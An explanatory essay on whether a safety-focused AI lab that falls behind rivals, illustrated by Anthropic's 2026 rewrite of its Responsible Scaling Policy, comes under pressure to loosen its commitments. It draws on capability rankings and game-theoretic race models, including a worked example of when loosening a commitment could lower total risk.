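# Pressure on a lagging safety-focused AI lab to loosen its own commitments

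## What it means for a cautious lab to fall behind and to loosen a commitment

Several companies that build advanced AI models have published promises about when they will add protections, hold back a release or stop training. A safety-focused lab is a developer that gives reducing catastrophic risk as a main reason for its existence and has published such promises. The question is whether such a lab comes under pressure to weaken its promises in order to catch up once a rival has a more capable model. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, traces one case. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in 2023 to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. It dropped the promise in February 2026, when the research institute Epoch AI rated OpenAI's newest model slightly above Anthropic's.

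### How a safety framework works

Developers set out these promises in a safety framework, a published policy on dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. The details differ, but the core commitment is that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain protections in place before continuing.

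OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas in which a model might contribute to severe harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For each area, OpenAI describes how the harm could come about and then sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger protections. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry when it gives someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools of 2021 did. It reaches Critical when it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could run the whole production cycle through connected equipment with no human involved.

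OpenAI runs evaluations, or tests of dangerous skills, during development and again before release. Testers have to draw out the most a model can do, since a capable model can look harmless under a poor test. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for this, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

The test result determines which safeguards a model needs to reduce the risk of misuse, theft or loss of control. If a model reaches the High threshold in biology, OpenAI must secure it against theft, and must have protections against misuse before releasing it to outsiders. At the Critical threshold, the company commits to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or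 reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the leaders. The company therefore sets the threshold, runs the test, judges the result and chooses the remedy, and competitive pressure could influence any of these steps.

Williams and Freund count twelve companies with a safety framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and others, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, followed. Lawmakers have since built on the frameworks in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Anthropic meets its duties under these laws through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so rewriting the RSP does not by itself change those duties.

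### What "behind" means

A lab is lagging when its best model is less capable than the strongest rival's at the date in question, and the gap is how far it trails the leader. Capability is separate from revenue, which helps pay for the next model, and from computing power, which limits how large a model a lab can train and how many customers it can serve. A lab can lead in one of these and trail in another, and investors can press even a lab that has the best model in the industry. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat its rivals on many tests in November 2026, the same month in which the company expected to list its shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

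For capability, the handiest single number is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one scale. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. That gives a rough exchange rate, with one point worth about 26 days of progress at the frontier. Between March 2025 and June 2026 the top place passed from one company to another five times:

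| Date | New leader | Score | Previous best | Margin | Margin in days of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 144.6 | 142.7 | 2.0 | 51 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 147.1 | 144.6 | 2.4 | 63 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 153.1 | 150.3 | 2.8 | 72 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 155.1 | 153.1 | 2.0 | 52 |
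| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 162.5 | 161.7 | 0.8 | 20 |

The last of these margins is well within the uncertainty of the scores. Epoch AI's 90% range is about 159 to 166 for Fable 5 and about 159 to 165 for the OpenAI model it overtook. The table also makes the race look more even than it was. Google led twice, for 16 and 23 days, and OpenAI led the rest of the time until June 2026. A lab in third place can also be much further behind. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 8.4 points above Anthropic's best model, a gap equal to about seven months of progress.

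The lead has since changed again. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 164. After the next round of releases, in November 2026, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) placed both models at the top of the index, and the AI commentator Zvi described them as level in *AI #195*.

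Who is behind also depends on the skill being tested. On software engineering alone, Lee found the order reversed, with Fable 5.1 at 167 and GPT-6 Astra at 164. The ranking can also shift with the mix of tests, which Artificial Analysis, the publisher of a competing index, changed twice within about a week in September 2026. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reported that Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61, then by 57 to 55, and then the two tied at 53. At that tied score, GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63, so a customer who cared about price would probably have preferred GPT-6 Astra. The effort setting can change the ranking too. Fable 5.2 led the same index in November at its maximum setting, but at a lower one it tied with its rivals at 62, as Zvi noted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

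These figures cover only models that outsiders can test, but a lab's managers also know about the models they have not yet released. OpenAI dated its revised framework 15 April 2025. Judged by released models, it was then behind Google, whose Gemini 2.5 Pro had led for two weeks. OpenAI retook the lead the next day by releasing o3, so its managers can hardly have thought they were behind while they were finishing the text.

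### Four ways to loosen a commitment

Loosening is a change that makes a commitment less demanding. A developer can do it in four ways:

1. Move a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and kept only a higher one, for models that could pack two years of AI progress into one.
2. Weaken the safeguards that a threshold triggers. In May 2025, as the revision log of Anthropic (2026) records, the company narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.
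3. Shorten testing before release. A developer that used to give outside testers a month with a model might give them a week.
4. Widen deployment. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions, to organisations that apply for it for cybersecurity or biomedical work, and opening it to every subscriber would be a loosening.

It is sometimes unclear whether a revision loosens a commitment. Anthropic said it changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 to track the threat more closely, which leaves open whether the threshold went up or down. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI called for evaluations fast enough to keep pace with more frequent releases, with occasional deeper checks on those evaluations. Whether this is less demanding depends on how much the fast evaluations miss.

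A lab can also loosen a commitment without changing its text, because someone has to judge whether a model has crossed the line. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi disputed a later judgment that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. He cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. The estimate concerned a newer internal model, which Zvi judged close enough in ability. Whoever is right, a lenient reading of a test result does not appear in a revision log, so outsiders will find it harder to detect than any of the four changes above.

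How risky a model appears depends on what its developer compares it with. OpenAI's biology threshold uses the tools of 2021 as the baseline. A developer can instead consider its model's marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what rivals' models already cause. As rivals release stronger models with weak safeguards, the marginal risk of one more model shrinks while the total risk grows. Some frameworks account for rivals directly through a competitor clause, which makes a commitment depend on what rivals do or on who is ahead.

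### Telling the causes apart

A lab that loosens a commitment while it is behind may have done so for reasons other than its position. It may have learned that the rule was badly designed. Williams and Freund describe one such flaw in Anthropic's old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger very demanding measures or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. The rule may also have been too burdensome. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, stressed how much effort the existing safeguards had taken and argued that the strictest security levels were not yet possible. Or politics may have changed. Karnofsky also thought that sufficient regulation was unlikely, and a lab might well keep a demanding promise while it expects a law to bind its rivals, then drop it once the law looks unlikely. Anthropic's people raised all of these reasons,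 along with the danger of falling behind, in defence of a single rewrite, so one change can have several causes.

Evidence that the lag itself caused a lab to loosen a commitment must meet three conditions. The lab's position relative to its competitors on the date of the change must be known, the loosening must have come after that position got worse, and developers that were ahead must not have loosened their commitments in the same way.

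The second condition matters because a lab can be behind for so long that all its policy changes happen during that time. On Epoch AI's scores, Anthropic trailed from September 2024 until June 2026. It revised its policy seven times in that period, and some of the revisions tightened it. In April 2026, for example, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body at the company, the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic was behind for all seven revisions, so being behind cannot explain why some loosened the policy and others tightened it. A brief loss of the lead also explains little if a policy takes months to write.

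Anthropic's revision of October 2024 meets the first two conditions but proves little about whether competitive pressure caused it. The company had held the top place since June. On 12 September OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the better of which scored 136.6 against 130.0 for Anthropic's best. Thirty-three days later Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six. The timing is consistent with pressure, but the company said that its last round of tests had run three days over while staff improved them, and that it wanted to avoid rushed work. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing, among other things, whether OpenAI was also testing less often while it was ahead.

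If the leader makes the same change at about the same time, cost, politics or a design fault common to all the frameworks is a better explanation than rank. Imitation complicates this comparison. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worried that some would use the 2026 rewrite as an excuse to lower their own commitments. If a leader copied a laggard in this way, rank would seem to have made no difference, even if the laggard had moved first because it was behind.

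A lab that loosens a commitment because it fears falling behind is even harder to classify. Anthropic's 2026 argument was based on where it would end up if it slowed down alone. A lab in first place can make the same argument, and if it loosens a commitment for that reason, the cause is competition rather than a lag.

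## What race models predict about the team that is behind

A mathematical model of a race can separate the effect of being behind from the effect of having a rival, because the modeler can keep the rivalry fixed and change only the gap. Several groups of researchers have built such models for AI and other dangerous technologies. In all of them, a few competitors want to get ahead, and each can go faster by taking less care. The models disagree about whether the leader or the laggard takes the greater risk. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how much luck matters and whether waiting makes the technology safer.

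The model predicts an equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. A real company may resist the incentives that lead to those choices.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) described a model that several later authors took as their starting point. In it, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its speed is scored as c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Any increase in safety therefore lowers a team's score by the same amount. A team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3, and loses to a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.4.

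The winner then deploys its AI. With probability s all goes well, and with probability 1 − s a disaster strikes every team. In the example, the chance of disaster is 80%. The loser's safety level doesn't affect this chance, because the loser never finishes its AI.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity and is the same for all teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random draw between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Skill usually decides the race when µ is large, because capabilities differ widely, but when µ is small the teams are close enough that a little corner-cutting can decide it.

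How much care a team takes depends on what it knows. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams face the same problem and choose the same safety level. Cutting safety by a small amount, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the added risk balance at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. For two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5.

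If each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. For two teams and e = 1, this is half the team's capability, so a team with capability 0.4 chooses safety 0.2 and a team with capability 0.8 chooses 0.4. The weaker team takes more risk because its precautions help only if it wins, and it will probably lose, so it gives up little by reducing them. It still scores lower, with 0.2 against the stronger team's 0.4.

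Once every capability is public, only the gap between the top two teams matters. The pursuer can win by setting its safety below the leader's by slightly more than the gap, which gives it a payoff of about s − gap, where s is the leader's safety. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e) × s. The leader can raise its safety only until these payoffs are equal, at s = gap/e, because beyond that point the pursuer does better by cutting corners and winning. With e = 1, a gap of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2, and a gap of 0.5 gives a level of 0.5.

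For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have:

| Spread of capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is always safest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own, a result Armstrong and colleagues called surprising. Whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on enmity and on µ. With private knowledge, a race is dangerous only if the winner is weak, which means that every team must be weak. With public knowledge, it can be dangerous if two strong teams are close in capability. As µ grows and capabilities spread out, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance that two strong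 teams are close.

More teams usually mean more danger. With µ = 1 and e = 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80% if the teams have no information, and from 67% to 83% if they have full information. The exception is a race with private information and a large µ, where an extra team can lower the risk by making a weak winner less likely.

### Who causes the danger

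The team that is behind chooses a lower safety level than the leader, whether it knows only its own capability or everyone's. For the public case, in which every team's capability is known, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives the laggard's safety level as (1 − e) × gap/e, where e is enmity and the gap is the leader's advantage in capability. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4 and the laggard 0.2. But the laggard loses the race in both the private and public cases, so its low safety level never causes a disaster. In the public case, the danger comes from the leader, which takes fewer precautions as the laggard gets closer and none when the gap is zero.

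In the private case, the weaker team knows that its own capability is low and concludes that another team is probably ahead, but it does not know this. Real AI labs are somewhere between the two cases, since they can test their rivals' released models but not the unreleased ones. In the public case, a near-tie such as the one between Anthropic and OpenAI in November 2026 is the worst position for whichever company is slightly ahead. A company that is disappointed by its own unreleased model and knows nothing about its rivals' unreleased models is closer to the private case.

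Under this model's scoring rule, fear of disaster can justify cutting some safety to stay ahead, but never to catch up. Only enmity can make a team that is behind cut its safety to overtake. Suppose a team cares only about avoiding disaster (e = 0) and has capability 0.8, while the leader has capability 1 and safety 0.4. The leader's score is 0.6, so the cautious team can win only by setting its safety below 0.2. That would raise the chance of disaster from 60% to more than 80%, so the team would rather lose. Now suppose the cautious team has capability 1 and a careless rival has capability 0.8 and safety 0.2. The cautious team can win with safety just under 0.4, which leaves everyone better off than if the rival had won.

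That conclusion assumes that precautions slow every team by the same amount. A safety-focused lab may believe that it gets more protection from each month of delay than its rivals do. If it is right, it could overtake them and still be the safer winner, so much of the case for catching up depends on that belief.

### What changes when luck plays a part

Emery-Xu and colleagues doubted that the slightest lead guarantees a win, so they added a number, m, for how decisive a lead is. A team's chance of beating its rival is then 1/(1 + exp(−m × d)), where d is its lead in score. At m = 0, each team has an even chance. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning at m = 6 and an 88% chance at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the one that Armstrong and colleagues described.

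In the main numerical example, with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m, the decisiveness of the race, is above about 6. Below that, it is safer. Public knowledge leads teams to cut corners if they find they are close together, and to compete less hard if they find they are far apart. When luck matters more, cutting corners improves a team's chances less, so the second effect is larger. Under private knowledge, no team can be sure it is too far behind to win, so weak teams keep taking risks.

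Luck also means that the laggard sometimes wins, and then its low safety level raises the risk of disaster. A safety-focused lab might therefore do more harm by cutting corners in an unpredictable race than in a predictable one, although it would also have less reason to cut them.

It is uncertain how decisive a small lead is in AI development. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft of the same study, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) suggested that small leads would matter a lot if progress came from running known methods on more computing power, and less if it needed new ideas that any team might find. The frequent changes of leader since March 2025 suggest that a small lead in released AI models is not very decisive. However, these changes are weak evidence about the kind of race that the race models describe, because they happened over a long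 series of product releases and the race models assume a single finish.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause harm. This matters for AI because the second and third companies also release their models, and a criminal can misuse any of them. In the revised model, overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety levels. Risk rises with the loser's weight, both because losers tend to be weaker teams that take less care and because each team can leave part of the safety work to the others, as countries do with cutting carbon emissions.

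A cautious lab may be an exception. In the 2022 draft, when each team knows only its own capability, weak teams choose full safety if enmity is low enough and the loser's share of the risk is large enough. Such a team expects to lose, does not mind losing very much, and can still make the outcome safer by being careful. Of these models, this is probably the closest to a lagging lab that is sincere about catastrophic risk.

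The historical examples are less convincing. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the race for long-range nuclear missiles, in which American officials hurried in the late 1950s because they believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 they had learned that the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union only 4. Yet by 1965 the United States had built more than 1,000. The mistaken belief can explain the hurry before 1961, but the United States built most of its missiles after officials knew it was ahead.

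### When a laggard waits and when it gambles

In the models so far, each team makes a single choice. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) instead models two rivals that gain knowledge over time. It was written with states and weapons in mind, but the structure would fit companies too. Each player has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it has some chance of moving up a level. It then decides whether to use the technology now or wait. It can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands better and is less likely to cause a disaster. At level 3 the technology is perfectly safe and effective. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, with e between 0 and 1.

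In the interesting case, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard is at level 1. If the laggard acts now, it must use the only version it has, which it barely understands. In one numerical example, such an attempt causes a disaster 11% of the time. If it also wins 3% of the time and fails without causing a disaster in the remaining 86%, it looks like a bad bet.

Leaving aside later rounds, a laggard that expects to lose anyway gains e if it wins and loses a further 1 − e if it causes a disaster. The bet is worth taking if 0.03 × e is greater than 0.11 × (1 − e), which requires an enmity of at least 0.79. The laggard therefore gambles only if it considers defeat nearly as bad as the disaster. In general, the bet is worth taking if enmity multiplied by the chance that the attempt ends in either victory or disaster (here 14%) exceeds the chance of disaster (11%). The full model, with many rounds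 and a leader that responds, has a somewhat different threshold, but the laggard's choice still depends on the same product of enmity and effectiveness.

In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard gambles only if the rivals are very hostile to each other and it is not too far behind. It will wait if its technology hardly works, however much it hates its rival, or if it can live with defeat, even when its technology is good. The risk from a laggard is therefore highest when it is moderately far behind and can still win, but only by acting before it is ready.

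This is also why the shared risk can fall when the laggard catches up. At level 2, the laggard can build the same weak version but understands it better. In the example, its attempt still settles the race 14% of the time, but the chance of disaster falls from 11% to 1%. The laggard now has a fair chance of winning without being reckless, and the leader has less reason to hurry. When the laggard was desperate, the leader could gain by finishing early, partly because that would prevent the laggard from causing a disaster that would strike them both.

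With moderate enmity, the result is the opposite. The laggard waits while it is behind and starts racing when it catches up, so a tie is more dangerous than a gap. If enmity is lower still, below about 0.14 with the example's figures, both players wait until the technology is safe.

In another example, with an enmity of 0.3, both players use their most powerful technology as long as each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20% the laggard can hold back, and above 20% the leader can as well. Research that lowered the risk from 18% to 16% could therefore bring the laggard back into the race and make a disaster more likely overall, an effect Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. They do not conclude that safety research is bad, since a large enough improvement lowers the risk whatever the players do.

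In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public knowledge, a tie is always the most dangerous position, but in Stafford and colleagues' later model, a tie can be safer than a gap if enmity is high. The results differ because of learning. Armstrong and colleagues fixed each team's capability, so a laggard could make up ground only by giving up safety. Stafford and colleagues also let it make up ground by waiting, though a desperate laggard does not think it has time to wait. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reported that people who were behind in a laboratory race chose the unsafe option more often.

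### A leader that pauses and a follower that races

Two models from 2026 describe a leader that stops while the team behind carries on. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a question raised by AI executives' calls to slow frontier AI development. Two firms each choose how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady pace and raises the level of capability that society can handle. If the more capable firm exceeds that level, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

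Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In one, both firms race all the time. In the other, which they call pacing, the leader stops some distance beyond the safe level and waits until either safety research or its rival catches up. Firms that are level at the safe limit advance no faster than safety research allows. The follower races at full speed in both patterns. Only the most capable model creates risk, so the follower has no reason to slow down until it takes the lead.

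This is the purest form of the marginal-risk argument, but Fudenberg and Koh assume it, so their model is not evidence for it. A second company with a poorly guarded AI model gives thieves another target and criminals another tool, even if someone else has the best model.

Suppose that two firms start level at the safe limit, and that their profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced and by 10% if both kept pace with safety research. By a rough calculation, pacing is then better for them if racing brings an effective risk of disaster of more than 10% a year. They may still race, because at intermediate levels of risk both racing and pacing are equilibria, and each firm will race if it expects the other to. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care about a disaster only because they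 would lose profits. Firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would find restraint easier.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in a model where two states each choose to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the two are almost level and the perceived cost of a catastrophe is low, both race. When the gap is larger, in some cases the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races for a small chance to overtake. If the perceived cost is high enough, the laggard pauses too. Roussel and colleagues assume that this cost is the same for both sides. A safety-focused lab presumably puts it higher than its rivals do, and would stop racing at a point where an ordinary laggard would continue.

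A team may also react to what its rival does, whether it is ahead or behind. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulated a large population of developers that copy whichever strategy does best in *To regulate or not*. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some begin safely and then repeat their opponent's last move. This last strategy roughly resembles a competitor clause. In the main example, unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, but they may have a setback and lose all their gains.

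In a short race for a large prize, all developers do better under safe development once the chance of a setback is above 33%, but safe conduct spreads through the population only when that chance is above 78%. Between these figures, developers end up acting unsafely, and the copying strategy does not prevent it. In a long race, where the income along the way matters more than the final prize, safe conduct usually prevails. In such a race, the copying strategy does better than unconditional safety if outsiders seldom detect unsafe conduct, and worse if they often do.

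An unsafe rival moves faster, so a developer that copies its rival's safety choices has usually fallen behind by the time it responds. It then looks as if it is cutting corners to catch up, though its rule doesn't depend on how far behind it is. A real lab with a clause that ties its commitments to what competitors do could give the same impression.

### More rivals, more resources and a believable promise

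*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, spreading the same total resources over more firms increases total spending on speed and reduces total spending on safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it does.

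The expected value to a firm of achieving AGI also turns from positive to negative when the number of firms passes a critical level, but the firms race even then. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win. This pressure comes from the number of competitors and would affect a leader as much as a laggard.

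Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on the same critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer when it comes, because the firms spend some of them on precautions, but when there are many, extra resources make it more dangerous. This result is about resources that all the firms receive, so it does not show that giving more computing power to a lagging safety-focused lab alone would make that lab more careful.

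*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concluded that if a catastrophe would harm all the players equally no matter who deployed first, its size would not affect when they deploy, unless liability or an agreement to share the prize changed who stood to lose. Fudenberg and Koh found instead that a high enough risk rules out endless racing. In their model, a firm that pauses can lower the risk because its rival then has reason to hold back too.

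A promise can help in the same way. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that if one firm can convincingly commit itself to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down as well. Armstrong and colleagues did not study promises, but their public-knowledge model implies that a laggard does better by keeping a strict unilateral commitment than by dropping it. If two teams have a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, then without a promise the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60%, and the laggard's expected payoff is 0.2. If the laggard binds itself to full safety, the leader can choose full safety too and still win, so the chance of disaster drops to zero and the laggard's expected payoff rises to 0.5.

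The leader could not do the same alone. If it bound itself to full safety, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.8, and would choose to. The laggard's promise works only if the leader believes it, which is difficult if the laggard can rewrite its policy at any time. The promise also does nothing if a third team is just as close behind. A safety-focused lab in third place, with two closely matched rivals ahead of it, could not calm the race by its own restraint.

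The models differ as follows on who takes less care, and each has at least one assumption that suits a safety-focused lab poorly:

| Model | Who cuts safety | Under what conditions | Assumption that fits a safety-focused lab badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, own capability known | Weak teams most, though the weaker team loses | Low capability and high enmity | Precautions slow every team by the same amount |
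| Armstrong and colleagues, all capabilities known | The leader, because of a close pursuer; the laggard too, but it loses | A gap smaller than the enmity | Only the winner's AI can do harm |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Close rivals if capabilities are public, weak teams if they are private | A decisive race; more so if losers add risk | Both sides have the same enmity |
| Stafford and colleagues | The laggard, and sometimes the leader in response | High enmity and a laggard with a real chance of winning | The laggard considers defeat almost as bad as disaster |
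| Fudenberg and Koh | The follower always races; the leader does when the risk is low | Only the most capable model creates risk | Firms mind a disaster only for their lost profits |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | All firms | Many firms sharing the same resources | Being first is worth far more than a rival's safe success |

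## The argument that a cautious lab must keep up to do any good

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a team that fears only disaster has no reason to cut safety to catch up. The conclusion changes if the team can match its rivals' speed while taking more care than they do. Anthropic's leaders believe roughly this about their own company, and it supports an argument for staying near the front:

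1. Less careful developers will go on building more powerful AI whatever a cautious lab does.
2. A lab's influence on safety research, industry norms and law depends on having models at or near the frontier.
3. A strict promise to pause, kept alone, would cost the lab that position.
4. The lab may therefore lower the total risk by loosening its promise.

Anthropic gave most of this reasoning in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It wrote, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge That Was Supposedly the Whole Point*, that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful companies could no longer study how to make AI safe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone if Anthropic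 stopped training models. Anthropic made the same point in a June 2026 blog post about AI systems that improve themselves. It wrote that slowing down would be good, but could leave everyone less safe if the slowdown let "the least cautious actors catch up technologically". Olson criticized that line in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*

The second premise predates Anthropic. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first, but they kept this belief. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that they thought leading on safety required building advanced models as well as writing papers.

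### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), explained how one company's care is supposed to spread to others, which he calls the "race to the top". Other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented staff, and rivals that want the same people have to match those practices. Detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic. He wrote that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in that practice.

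Amodei described the race to the top as an attempt to change how rivals behave, not a rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. It could therefore succeed even if a rival reached the most powerful system first. He acknowledged that a leading company does more to raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the whole field.

The argument's defenders are less settled on how much rank matters than the second premise suggests. In an October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, Amodei wrote that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" when Anthropic is at the frontier. Zvi reprinted the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin had criticized Anthropic for, among other things, a comment that "you can't do safety from second place". According to Zvi, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled that episode better, and in November he wrote that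 the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading.

### When loosening lowers the total risk

An example with invented numbers shows how the argument can work. A careful lab that is behind has a 10% chance of building a decisive AI system first, and a 5% risk of causing a disaster if it gets there first. Otherwise a rival builds it first, with a 30% risk of disaster. The total risk of disaster is 0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 30% = 27.5%.

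If the lab loosens its promise, its chance of winning rises to 20% and its own risk to 15%. The total risk is now 0.20 × 15% + 0.80 × 30% = 27.0%. The lab has tripled the risk from its own system, but the total has fallen by half a percentage point because the rival's riskier system is now less likely to come first.

Now suppose the rivals relax too when they see the lab do so, and their risk rises from 30% to 32%. The total risk becomes 28.6%, so the lab should have kept its promise.

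In general, let p0 be the lab's chance of winning and d0 its risk of disaster if it keeps the promise, p1 and d1 the same quantities if it loosens, and D the rivals' risk. The total risk is D − p(D − d), which is the rivals' risk minus the improvement that the lab brings about by sometimes winning in their place. As long as D stays the same, the lab should loosen only if

p1(D − d1) > p0(D − d0)

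In the example, the left side is 3.0 percentage points and the right side 2.5. The table gives the value at which each quantity would reverse the result if the others stayed fixed:

| Quantity | In the example | Loosening no longer helps | What the lab has to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning with the promise (p0) | 10% | above 12% | Tests of released models, and its own plans |
| Chance of winning after loosening (p1) | 20% | below 16.7% | The same, plus a guess at how much time the promise costs |
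| Own risk after loosening (d1) | 15% | above 17.5% | Tests that it designs and judges itself |
| Rivals' risk (D) | 30% | below 25% | What rivals publish, and their known accidents |
| Rivals' risk once they have reacted | 30% | above 30.6% | Almost nothing |

A lab can roughly estimate its chances, and it knows its own models better than anyone else does, but it sees much less of its rivals' precautions. People who left another company because they thought it careless will tend to overestimate D and underestimate their own lab's risk, and both errors favour loosening. In this example, an error of two and a half points in the estimate of the lab's own risk is enough to reverse the answer, and nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster that precisely.

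If the lab has several rivals, the effect of loosening its commitments also depends on which rival it would displace. If all of its extra chance of winning comes at the expense of another careful lab with a 10% risk, then loosening until its own risk is 15% increases the overall risk, however reckless the other companies are.

The race to the top also affects D. If staying near the front lets the lab bring its rivals' risk down from 30% to 28%, the total risk after loosening is 25.4%, a far larger improvement than the half point it gained by winning more often. Much therefore depends on whether rivals become more or less careful when a cautious lab stays in the race by loosening its commitments.

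### Rivals who ignore a pause but follow an example

The first two premises are in some tension, because rivals supposedly carry on when a cautious lab stops but change their conduct when it sets an example while in the lead.

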